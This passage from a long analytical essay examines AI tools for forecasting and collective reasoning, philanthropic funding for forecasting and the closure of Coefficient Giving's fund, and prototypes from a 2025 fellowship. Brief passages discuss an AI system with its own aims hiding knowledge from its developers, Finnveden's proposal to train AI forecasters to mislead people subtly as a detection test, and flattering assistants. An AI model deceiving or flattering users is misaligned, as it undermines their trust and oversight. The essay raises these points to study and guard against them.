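All of this assumes that people use the tools, and Vaintrob says more than once that she worries about adoption. She suggests improving the platforms people already rely on, or building for particular decision makers who want help. She also wants a benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after using an AI system, so that developers compete on it. None of these suggestions addresses the reasons some officials have to avoid an accurate answer, which were already the main obstacle to using forecasts in government.

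### Bringing the tools forward

The third premise applies differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in the early 2000s. Safety techniques might keep up with new AI systems if AI can do safety research before it can do research on making AI more powerful, but they might fall behind permanently if the order is reversed. When two capabilities are due at about the same time, speeding up or delaying one by a few months can change which comes first. Forethought adds that when AI is improving quickly, a tool can also get much better in a few months.

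One could apply the idea to AI by speeding up or slowing down either applications or the basic designs underneath them. Vaintrob has concentrated on speeding up applications. She sees this as similar in spirit to d/acc, a movement to favour defensive and decentralised technologies, but she considers only AI and gives priority to existential risks. Her applications include the tools for understanding and coordination, as well as some that target a particular danger, such as screening for pandemic viruses.

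Forethought proposes several ways to speed up the development and adoption of an application. People can collect training data, such as records of mistakes that decision makers later recognised, and create tests that give developers a target. They can also write the software that guides a model through a task, persuade AI companies to devote more computing power to the application, or remove whatever stops customers from adopting it.

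Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine this moving an important application forward by decades. They expect it to save a few weeks or months at most for the most obviously profitable applications, and perhaps many months or even years for neglected ones. They offer no record of past projects that achieved such speed-ups. 80,000 Hours cites the slow arrival of mRNA vaccines, which shows that a technology can take a long time to be put to use, but not that a small charitable project could have shortened the delay.

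Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that two years earlier, the quality of the underlying models was the main limit on such tools. Many useful tools could now probably run on existing models, so the effort people put into building them matters more. That supports the third premise for now, although a tool that needs only effort will be easy to copy once AI can do most of the building.

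One objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify three ways this could cancel a project's effect. Companies may have already taken the best opportunities. A charity may start something a company would otherwise have started, so the company moves on and the total amount of work stays the same. Or automation may make the work so cheap that anyone could repeat it later. Like 80,000 Hours, they recommend tools with few paying customers. They add that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose work that AI will be slow to automate. A successful demonstration might also attract commercial money to a neglected area.

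At present, the most money goes to other uses of AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is speeding up AI research. A company that follows customer demand will therefore improve the systems that make AI advance faster, and tools for governing AI may well lag behind. But businesses also pay for forecasts and help with negotiations, so some of the tools on Forethought's list may not be neglected.

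Despite these uncertainties, Forethought recommends that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, including applications aimed at particular dangers. It thinks the share could reasonably pass half once the applications become important. 80,000 Hours, which accepts much of the same argument, would like a few hundred more people in its narrower area. The five premises are compatible with either number because they don't specify how large the speed-ups would be.

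### What six months might be worth

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on those details. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a month, a tool would cut it to 0.9%, and a project makes that tool available six months early. The chance of a catastrophe during those six months then falls from 5.85% to 5.28%, or by about 0.6 percentage points. After that the tool would have existed anyway, so the project gets no credit for its later benefits.

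If the project also makes dangerous AI arrive sooner but doesn't change when the world becomes safe from it, each extra month of danger subtracts one percentage point.

| Change to the invented case | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 |
| Only half as much benefit, because few people use the tool | 0.3 |
| A company would have released the tool one month after the project did | 0.1 |
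| A company would have released it at the same time | 0 |
| The project brings dangerous AI forward by 18 days | 0 |
| The project brings dangerous AI forward by a month | −0.4 |

The break-even point doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If r is the monthly risk, c is the share of it that the tool removes, and m is the number of months gained, the tool reduces the risk by about r × c × m. If the project brings danger forward by d months, it adds about r × d. The project therefore does more good than harm only if d is less than c × m, which here is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months, or 18 days. Someone who thinks AI is ten times more dangerous should care ten times as much about the result, but their break-even point is the same.

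In response to the worry that these projects could speed up AI, 80,000 Hours argues that any hype they create is tiny compared with the billions that companies already spend on building AGI. It is hard to believe that one small project could either bring AGI forward by 18 days or remove a tenth of the world's risk from AI. But the comparison depends on the ratio between the two effects, which stays the same if both are a thousand times smaller. That ratio varies from tool to tool.

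The case also assumes that risk is spread evenly over time, which leaves out the most favourable possibility for such projects. Nearly all the risk might instead come from a single decision, such as whether to release a particular system. The speed-up would then provide the tool's whole benefit if the decision fell within the six months, and no benefit otherwise.

### Choosing which capabilities to favour

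Supporters of these tools take seriously the worry that they could speed up AI. In *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* (2024), Ozzie Gooen lists this among the risks, along with helping malicious people. 80,000 Hours thinks that a system great at forecasting might also be better at planning, which could make it more dangerous, and considers AI fact-checkers much safer to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiation tool would barely affect how quickly AI advances. It might attract some investment to AI, but it would also occupy talented people who could have done work more central to AI progress. For tools with a larger effect, they recommend weighing the lost time against the benefits.

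Finnveden offers a more specific guide. He wants to improve certain abilities of AI relative to others, and he makes three comparisons.

The first distinction is between an AI system's ability to persuade people of true things and its ability to persuade them of anything. A company that trains a system only to change users' minds improves the second ability, and the system becomes equally useful to honest and dishonest people. Finnveden wants methods that make false claims harder to defend. For example, a system could break an argument into steps and let a person check some of them, so she can believe the claims that pass and be more sceptical of the rest.

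He also compares understanding the world (through work such as forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) with building new technologies (through work such as coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). He suspects, but is not confident, that favouring understanding is better, because new technologies can cause accidents or help someone make a biological weapon, and better understanding could reduce both risks.

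This helps only if one can improve people's ability to understand their situation without improving their ability to build things just as much. Finnveden gives four reasons to think this is possible. Builders usually get clearer feedback from experiments, and they can use more precise mathematical models. Their problems split more easily into separate specialities, while understanding a political situation requires combining messy information from many fields. Political bias is also a bigger problem for understanding than for building. He admits exceptions to all four. Strategic insight can also help a company decide what to build, so the two abilities are never completely separate.

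The remaining comparison is between abilities that developers can use for their own goals and abilities that only the AI system can use for its goals. For example, a system trained to predict share prices might develop excellent ways of reasoning about the world, but the company that trained it would see only the predictions. If the system had its own aims, it could use knowledge its developers lacked to surprise them. Finnveden therefore supports research on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, and on using AI to help people supervise AI more capable than themselves. This research is largely the same as alignment research.

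All three comparisons depend on what people can measure. A developer can tell whether a user changed her mind more easily than whether she changed it to something true. It is also easier to see that a new technology works than to know whether releasing it will eventually cause a disaster. Training that relies on easy measurements will tend to improve the abilities Finnveden is less keen on.

### Misuse by people who want power

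People who understand the world better and cooperate more easily are usually better at getting what they want, including people who want to do harm. 80,000 Hours replies that malicious people are not that common. It thinks that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or can't find a better solution, and that the tools would help with all three.

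The reply is less reassuring because power is unequal. People who want power are more likely than others to end up with it, and one of them could do more damage than a large number of well-meaning users could prevent. Forethought is particularly worried about coordination tools, which a small clique might use to take power and keep it. Tools that help people make binding commitments could also help them extort opponents with believable threats. Humanity might even use them to make a permanent commitment before it was wise enough to choose well. An honest fact-checking tool seems much less useful for any of these purposes.

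In 2026 Forethought returned to the subject in *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, which argues that AI may give powerful people better opportunities to distort what others believe, as they have often tried to do. Access to the best systems and computing power will probably be unequal. If most people learn about the world through AI, whoever controls the systems can influence many of them at once. This influence need not be planned, since a company might train a system partly to increase its own profits without thinking about how this would bias its answers.

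80,000 Hours and Finnveden both conclude that many people should have access to the tools. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. But a tool's makers may not be able to guarantee this. Systems often give better answers with more computing power, so two organisations with the same software can still get very different results. Whether the tools do more good than harm therefore depends partly on who can afford to run them well.

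### Whether early gains reinforce themselves

The main argument of Forethought's 2026 essay is that good and bad reasoning both tend to perpetuate themselves. People with good information and tools find it easier to recognise what would improve their reasoning further, while people who are badly misinformed find it harder to tell which sources deserve their trust. The essay gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of progress that led to more progress. Its example of bad reasoning perpetuating itself is cults, which often require members to cut off friends and family who question the group.

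AI could add two feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so both errors and accurate claims can pass from one generation to the next. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, so if people get used to flattering assistants, demand for honest ones may fall.

Two other forces work against this. Continuing to improve or corrupt a society's reasoning takes people's time and effort, and a propagandist needs willing helpers. People also adapt. They grow suspicious when lies become common and find new ways to check claims, while liars become more subtle when lies become easier to detect. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both forces, because it can replace the human helpers and may change the flow of information faster than people can adapt. The essay concludes that it is "decently likely" that collective epistemics could end up much better or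 much worse than in the past.

How much this adds to the case for early work depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose an improvement of size g leads to a further improvement of size f × g, then f² × g, and so on. If f is less than 1, the total is g/(1 − f), so with an f of 0.5 an early gain eventually doubles. If f is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them. Forethought doesn't estimate f, and its historical examples are cases where the feedback was evidently strong, so we can't learn from them how often a promising start failed.

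In a note to the essay, Forethought suggests that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement, since people could drift into closed information bubbles before institutions or regulators respond. Finnveden had made the related point, in Forethought's list of project ideas, that people may lose the judgment to choose something better if collective epistemics gets bad enough. These points support preventing early damage more than they support expecting one good tool to start a lasting improvement.

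### Progress where answers are cheap to check

Some readers of Forethought's 2026 essay objected in the comments that AI is improving fastest in the wrong fields, an objection the cryptographer Wei Dai has made for several years. AI systems need either a huge amount of training data or feedback that is fast and easy to get. In mathematics and coding, developers can give a system a problem, have a program check the answer, reward the system if it is right, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers can't do this for philosophy or long-range strategy because, as with distant forecasts, few answers can be checked.

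If Dai is right, AI by default does the opposite of differential technological development. It speeds up science, technology and the manipulation of people, where success is comparatively easy to measure, more than it speeds up the philosophy and strategy needed to handle them. It could even slow philosophy and strategy down, because a system that is better at producing plausible arguments than sound ones might convince people of its own bad ideas or reinforce theirs.

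Dai illustrates the difficulty with the tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies around any philosophical question. The tree grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it one must explore to reach the right answer. Philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. AI could extend the tree quickly, but it might have poor judgment about which branches matter, and the result might be too large for anyone to read in time. People would then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions as well.

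The record up to the end of 2026 fits the first half of this objection very well. AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports such a check for this one. Programmers can likewise run tests on code. Dai noticed a similar pattern within coding in early 2026. He reviewed almost none of the code that AI wrote for his personal projects, but he had to do much more testing. The AI often broke features that had worked before, and its own tests missed problems that the written specification hadn't covered,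 such as a new button that didn't match the ones around it. In this one programmer's experience, the AI apparently did worst where nobody had written down what counted as success.

The evidence on softer fields is thinner. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Seth Herd, who has a background in neuroscience, describes a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues. It compared what people said while thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more time than the models thinking about how to approach a problem. As problems became less structured, the models used a narrower range of strategies when they should have used a wider one, and they often rechecked claims they had already verified. Another 2025 study that Herd cites found that models with extra training in reasoning were often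 worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. AI has improved a lot since then, so these studies are better evidence of where the weakness lay than of how large it is now.

People also set a fairly low standard in such fields. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that people and language models both tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests that people who overrate their own reasoning may also underrate what AI could do for strategy.

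It is hard to judge from past results exactly how far AI lags in strategy and philosophy, because the lack of easy checks also makes success hard to recognise. Mathematicians can agree within days that a machine's proof is correct, but if an AI system produced an excellent plan for governing AI, experts might argue about it for years. The absence of celebrated results could therefore mean that AI is bad at strategy, or that it is good and nobody can tell. Someone deciding whether to follow its advice would find it hard to tell which is true.

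The objection applies to some AI reasoning tools more than others. People can soon check a forecast about next month against what happened, and they can trace a quotation to its source. One commenter on Forethought's essay argues that most of the work in collective epistemics is checking of this kind, such as tracing where a claim came from and what evidence it depends on. AI could make this clerical work far more widely available without having any deep insights. Dai's criticism applies much more strongly to tools for moral philosophy or decades-long strategy, which are among the uses longtermists care about most.

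Finnveden proposes improving long-range forecasts by learning from shorter ones. He expects developers to have plenty of data on forecasts of tomorrow's news, and enough data on forecasts of the next year to learn which kinds of argument tend to work. They could then apply those lessons to more distant questions, if people understand the lessons well enough to judge whether they still hold. He also wants researchers to train AI forecasters to mislead people as subtly as possible, and test whether those people notice. If they don't, developers should assume that a scheming AI could deceive them about distant events too.

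Another possibility is to improve reasoning in these fields directly. When Dai asked Ben whether this could work without making AI much more capable in general, Ben suggested three routes. Developers could find ways for AI to learn from less data, pay for large collections of examples and feedback on good reasoning about unclear questions, or arrange existing models in larger systems that check their work. The first would probably make AI more capable in general, which Dai finds frightening. Herd hopes that models can learn to notice their own mistakes, but he concedes that this would also speed up progress towards AI that improves itself. More general ways of improving strategic reasoning therefore raise more concern about making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

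Dai has also suggested a reason the gap might eventually close. Scientists have to wait for the results of experiments, however quickly AI can think, and that could hold back new technology. Philosophy and strategy don't seem to involve similar delays, so AI could speed them up more. Dai says he isn't sure what follows from this. Thinking without waiting for results is an advantage only if the AI can tell its good ideas from its bad ones, and scientists use experiments to do that.

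## What did funders pay for, and why did a leading forecasting fund close?

Much of the charitable money for forecasting came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directs donors' money to causes ranging from malaria to AI safety, and its largest funding partner is the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving at first paid mainly for forecasting by people. It then paid for tests of forecasting bots, and in 2025 it invited proposals for AI reasoning tools. Within weeks of the deadline for proposals, it announced that it was closing the fund that had invited them.

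### From human forecasters to forecasting bots

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had supported forecasting since 2015 and made it a separate cause area in 2023. When it announced the new programme, it said the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. It wanted more decision makers to use forecasting, and more forecasts on questions that could change what they did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, got the most money. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* (2022) records support for a new forecasting platform and experiments on different techniques. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records a larger award, partly for research on how to forecast existential risks and recognise early warning signs. Metaculus received money to improve its platform. According to Longterm Wiki's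 *Metaculus — Platform Development*, Open Philanthropy hoped this would help people plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. AI was therefore already one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting human forecasters.

Three other grants paid for tests of how well language models forecast. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* (2024) describes a public benchmark of forecasts about geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes contests between language models and people, and its *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes a collaboration with Jacob Steinhardt's research group. All three grants came from Open Philanthropy's request for ways to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, part of its work on risks from AI. Forecasting tests are useful for that work because they measure how capable AI is becoming, even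 if no official uses the forecasts.

The institute publishes the scores of AI systems and people on the leaderboard of its benchmark, ForecastBench. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ForecastBench* (2024), acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant that covers three years of upkeep. It is unclear whether this is the institute's $100,000 benchmark grant in the table below.

Open Philanthropy also paid for forecasts about AI itself. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a panel of experts who would predict AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. Its *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes a project to define and forecast tripwires, meaning test results that would show an AI system had reached a worrying level of ability. It also funded FutureSearch to automate the writing of forecasting questions, which Open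 Philanthropy considered a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting tools.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Platform and research on techniques | $6,305,675 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General support | $10,080,000 |
| Metaculus | Better platform | $5,500,000 |
| FutureSearch | Automated question writing | $356,000 |
| FutureSearch | Benchmark for language models | $606,600 |
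| Metaculus | Tournaments between language models and people | $532,400 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Benchmark for language models | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel on AI progress | $1,071,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tripwires for AI systems | $358,850 |

These grants total about $24.9 million. The two benchmarks and the Metaculus tournaments account for $1.2 million of that, or about a twentieth. This figure understates the spending on bots, since the institute could also use its general support for them, but the small share suggests that the call for proposals was a large step.

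### The call for AI reasoning tools

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million in total for "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning". Coefficient Giving expected a typical successful project to receive between $100,000 and $1 million and last six months to two years. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave 30 January 2026 as the earliest closing date, and the final deadline was 6 February.

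People could apply from anywhere in the world and didn't need academic credentials, but Coefficient held companies and individuals to a higher standard than non-profits. It judged how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions if it did. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that they had worked with important decision makers, or that such people wanted the tool. Neither was required, even though slow adoption had been the main obstacle for earlier forecasting work.

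Under AI for forecasting, Coefficient wanted bots that could answer the kinds of questions on public platforms. It also wanted software for the work around a forecast, such as building a quantitative model, explaining the reasoning behind a probability, or breaking a vague question into smaller ones that someone can score. It was more cautious about paying for further tests of accuracy, and applicants had to make a strong case that a new test would improve on ForecastBench and competing tests.

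Coefficient wanted the forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people won't know what to do differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can use it to decide whether to introduce the tax.

AI for sound reasoning included research on when models help people reason well. Researchers might test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or whether rewording a question can push its answers towards a political ideology. Coefficient Giving also wanted tools that could trace a claim back through its sources, perhaps to where it first appeared, or read a debate and suggest bets that the two sides could make. It was much less certain about what it was looking for in this area than in forecasting, where it expected to fund more projects.

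It supported forecasting bots mainly because they could make good forecasts cheap enough to use much more widely. It thought the bots were close to matching a crowd of non-experts and might match superforecasters before 2030.

The case for sound reasoning depended more on what AI companies would neglect. They have commercial reasons to stop their models from inventing court cases, but subtler errors may never drive customers away. Mild flattery can even make users happier, so a company may have an incentive to leave it in. Like Vaintrob, Coefficient hoped public tests would push developers to compete on fixing such faults.

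Coefficient also shared the worry that decision makers under time pressure would make serious mistakes about advanced AI, but it expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with catastrophic risks. It argued that the principles of good forecasting and reasoning are fairly universal, so tools developed for one field would often work in others. This is plausible for a fact tracer, but less so for forecasting, because skill on short-range questions may not carry over to predicting the effects of a new kind of AI.

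Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto were the main writers of the call, with substantial input from Lukas Finnveden. They also thanked Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ozzie Gooen and Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, the largest recipient of forecasting grants. Several of these six people were leading advocates of AI reasoning tools. The group knew the field well, but a funder that consults mostly supporters may hear too little about why the tools might fail.

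Coefficient had seriously considered whether the projects might speed up dangerous AI, for instance by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase higher benchmark scores. It thought the overall effect was more likely to be good, because the sums were fairly modest, the projects would mostly apply existing models rather than fundamentally improve them, and the work should make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to define the call so that it didn't reward developing agentic or deceptive abilities.

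The weakest part of this answer is its appeal to the modest sums involved, because smaller sums limit the good the funding can do as well as the harm. 80,000 Hours' similar reply has the same weakness. The distinction between applying models and improving them is more helpful, but some of the proposed work does both. For example, Coefficient said it would like to see large sets of questions for training AI forecasters, and these are useful training data.

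### The closure

On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than planned. According to Coefficient, the fund has been inactive since 30 March, and "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

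Coefficient has given no public reason for closing the fund. Neither the notice to applicants nor the fund's page explains the decision, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated 12 March, doesn't mention it. The letter says that AI models have been reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted, but draws no conclusion about funding forecasters. Sempere (2026) discussed the closure in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, a forecasting newsletter, but only for paying subscribers. He told his other readers that he felt freer to speak now that a grant related to the newsletter would not continue.

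Coefficient closed the fund while its overall grantmaking was growing. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and nearly all its funds had bigger budgets for 2026. These figures don't show whether it had come to think less of forecasting or just wanted to organise its grants differently.

Coefficient's page about the call doesn't list the successful applicants or how much they received, so totals of what the field was paid shouldn't include the planned $8–10 million.

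### How much did forecasting receive?

The highest estimate of what effective altruists spent on forecasting, "near $100M", comes from Marcus Abramovitch, who was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. He argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that the results didn't justify the spending. His estimate excludes the billions of dollars that investors put into the commercial prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, but it seems to include charitable investments in companies such as Manifold, which a list of grants might miss.

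In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions. The centre's director replied that this was false and that it earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch said he had added up figures from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and would correct the post, but the claim still appears in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy. In a later discussion, he said he might tally every grant and investment, but still thought they came to about $100 million.

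A mistake of a few million dollars about the Swift Centre wouldn't change that total much. The bigger problem is that he didn't show how he calculated it. The grants in the table add up to about a quarter of his total. They are only some of one funder's grants, so the true total must be higher than their sum, but we can't tell from them whether it is closer to $50 million or $100 million.

Other estimates in the same discussion seem to conflict. One commenter guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of longtermist money went to forecasting, and thought even that total included AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Another commenter reported that Coefficient's Forecasting Fund alone granted $15.9 million in 2025.

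Timing may explain part of the difference. Open Philanthropy awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million in February 2025 for three years of work. If the $15.9 million includes all of that award, spreading it evenly over the three years would reduce the 2025 figure to about $9.2 million, before adding that year's share of earlier grants.

The definition of forecasting matters even more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which studies the trajectory of AI. Counting this grant as forecasting would nearly quadruple the total in the table. Most people would probably call Epoch AI's work research on AI, but its data help people make the same predictions that forecasting platforms collect.

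Some defenders of forecasting also thought funders had spent the money badly. The Swift Centre's director said that most of it had gone to platforms and research, and that a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms like Metaculus. One of its forecasters complained that Coefficient favoured established organisations over smaller and stranger projects. Both work for an organisation that might benefit from a different approach. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute received 72% of the money in the table, which fits the forecaster's complaint, although a fuller list would probably include more small recipients.

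### Who else was paying?

Small organisations had few other sources of funding. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which made Squiggle, writes in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it struggled to raise money, even though it mostly asked for much less than $1 million. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient's Forecasting Fund showed interest, but "both closed fairly quickly". Most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety or biological risks.

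Some money was still available. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, said it had made many forecasting grants, some recently. The latest large grant helped an international security think tank start a forecasting practice. The Future of Life Foundation paid stipends to people who built AI reasoning tools in its 2025 fellowship. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has about $1 million to start with, and EA Funds hopes to raise much more. It covers early-stage projects on transformative AI in general, so makers of reasoning tools will have to compete with other AI projects.

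### What the move to an AI fund shows

Open Philanthropy's AI-risk area was already paying for forecasting before the forecasting fund closed. Five of the grants in the table, worth about $2.7 million together, came from that area. They funded the two benchmarks, the Metaculus tournaments, the expert panel and the tripwire project. The closure may not have changed anything for work like this, so forecasting paid for from an AI fund isn't necessarily old work under a new name.

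It is also hard to tell from a grant's name what work it pays for. The Forecasting Research Institute's two largest grants were for forecasting in general, even though most of its funding has gone to work on AI or automation. If Coefficient now paid for the same work from an AI fund, the label would be more accurate.

The move changes what forecasting projects compete with. A commenter on Abramovitch's post argued that if forecasting is mostly useful for AI safety, it should have to do as much good as other spending on AI safety. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison, but thought that measuring AI's progress and risks deserved its own share of the budget. That budget is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The whole call for proposals would have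 cost at most 1% of that. A forecasting project that is clearly useful for AI safety may therefore be easier to fund than before, despite the tougher competition.

Projects unrelated to AI could lose funding, although some of Coefficient's other funds might support them. Its farm animal welfare team, for example, could pay for forecasts about cultivated meat. The change was mostly administrative if Coefficient kept supporting the same kinds of projects, but it narrowed its support for forecasting if it kept the panels on AI and stopped paying for work on geopolitics. A list of the forecasting grants it made after the closure would be the best evidence of which happened. Abramovitch was happy to see the fund close but still expected Coefficient to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in each of 2026 and 2027.

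## Which tools were designed and built, and what came of the 2025 fellowship?

In the summer before Coefficient Giving's deadline, another funder, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, paid people to build prototypes in a 12-week programme from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Its announcement, FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF described the programme as between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would pick an application, build a prototype, plan its development and present the work to possible funders, including FLF. The programme reportedly had 30 fellows and more than 25 projects, so the stipends alone would have totalled between $750,000 and $1.5 million.

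FLF thought the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Its reasons were similar to Forethought's, and it also hoped that good tools would stop small cliques from exploiting less coordinated groups. But a prototype would first have to become a reliable product and reach someone with power over AI in time to prevent a bad decision. Twelve weeks is long enough to do little more than find out whether a product is worth building.

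### A bot that writes corrections

One of the first results was a bot for Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write short corrections to posts and other users vote on which ones to show. X began accepting notes from software in July 2025. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the blogger nathanpmyoung, describes a bot, funded by FLF and the investor Jaan Tallinn, that wrote the first AI note X's users approved.

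When enough users ask for a note on a post, X sends the post to the bot, which passes it to Perplexity, an AI search service that summarises articles with citations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then decides whether the post needs correcting and, if so, drafts a note of fewer than 280 characters with a link. Language models sometimes produce fake links, so the bot opens the page and has Claude check that its text supports the note. Filters then remove notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes claiming that something did not happen. The remaining notes go to X, where people vote on them as they would on any other note.

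The filter against negative claims addresses a real weakness, since a handful of search results can't prove that something didn't happen. They can, however, supply a fact for readers to set against a rumour. The developer's instructions to the model include an example based on rumours at the end of August 2025 that President Trump had died. The bad note declares the rumours false, while the good one reports that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August and links to Reuters. The bot still made negative claims despite these measures.

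In three weeks, people saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times, though that count doesn't show how many readers believed them. The developer still called the bot mediocre, and X was sending it only a very small fraction of the eligible posts.

Volunteers already wrote notes on X, and sites such as Snopes had checked facts for years. The only new element was that a bot wrote the notes. Its main advantage is speed, because a correction is most useful before a false claim has spread.

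### Scenarios in fifteen minutes

*Deep Future*, another project from the fellowship, is an agent that automates scenario planning. This method dates from the Cold War, when the US military and the research organisation RAND used it to prepare for several possible futures instead of just one. Its developer says the agent can do a multi-day analysis in about 15 minutes.

The user starts with a question that has a date and a scope, such as what cancer research will look like in ten years. The agent searches for forces already changing the field, lists the main actors, and ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty. One common next step is to cross two important, uncertain forces in a grid. For cancer research, these might be whether public funding rises or falls and whether AI-designed drugs succeed or fail in trials, which gives four futures. The planner then works out what each future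 would be like, which early signs would point to it, and which strategies would work in most of them. Because the agent keeps its search results, the user can trace an assumption back to the event or trend behind it.

The developer thought the early prototypes were promising but not as good as an experienced human facilitator. In earlier experiments, scenario analysis had improved accuracy only modestly or not at all. *Deep Future* reasonably answers that scenarios are for exploring possibilities, not making predictions. But that makes the tool harder to test than a probability forecast, because four sufficiently different scenarios will usually include something like what happens. A proper test would have to compare the plans people make with and without the tool.

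A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different problem, which was that if software produces the scenarios, training senior staff in scenario planning may look like a waste of money. The reader argued that this training probably improves everyday decisions too, because staff learn to think about long-term effects. The reply was that developers should build tools that help people do more scenario planning themselves, and that Deep Future's developer has a similar view.

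### Markets that pay for reasons

Prediction markets give a price without an explanation, a weakness that other researchers have worked on. *Tell Me Why* (2025), published some months before the fellowship began, proposes paying people for their reasons as well as their probabilities. A group's forecast should be more confident than its members' only if they have different evidence, which their reasons might reveal but their probabilities alone don't. *Tell Me Why* proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under its scheme, meaning that nobody expects to gain by misreporting as long as the others are honest.

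In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) go further and use the evidence people submit to settle the bet. People can trade, submit evidence, or do both. The main example is a market on which language model is best at some task. No future event will answer that, so participants submit test questions with answers. Once the market has K questions, it calculates θᵢ, the share that model i answered correctly. It then draws the winner at random, giving model i a probability of exp(θᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the models. The number τ controls how strongly the draw favours higher scores.

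Suppose there are 100 questions, model A gets 70% right, model B gets 50% right, and τ is 0.1. Model A then wins with probability e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵), or about 88%. A trader who has bet on A might hold back a question that both models get right and submit one that only A gets right. This raises A's chance to about 89%, so traders gain little by picking evidence selectively. But the market pays out on the weaker model about one time in eight. A smaller τ would make that rarer, but when the scores are close it would also give each question more influence and traders more reason to be selective.

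Somebody also has to check that the questions are relevant and the answers are correct. Hossain and colleagues propose that a language model do this and that people be able to stake money to dispute its rulings. They prove their results for idealised traders, so it is unclear how real traders would behave.

### Deliberation, with and without a chatbot

People used software for group deliberation well before language models became common. On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Statistical software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that appeal to several groups. According to mySociety's *Colin Megill*, a profile of the Polis co-founder, Taiwan's government has used Polis nationally and Amsterdam has used it citywide.

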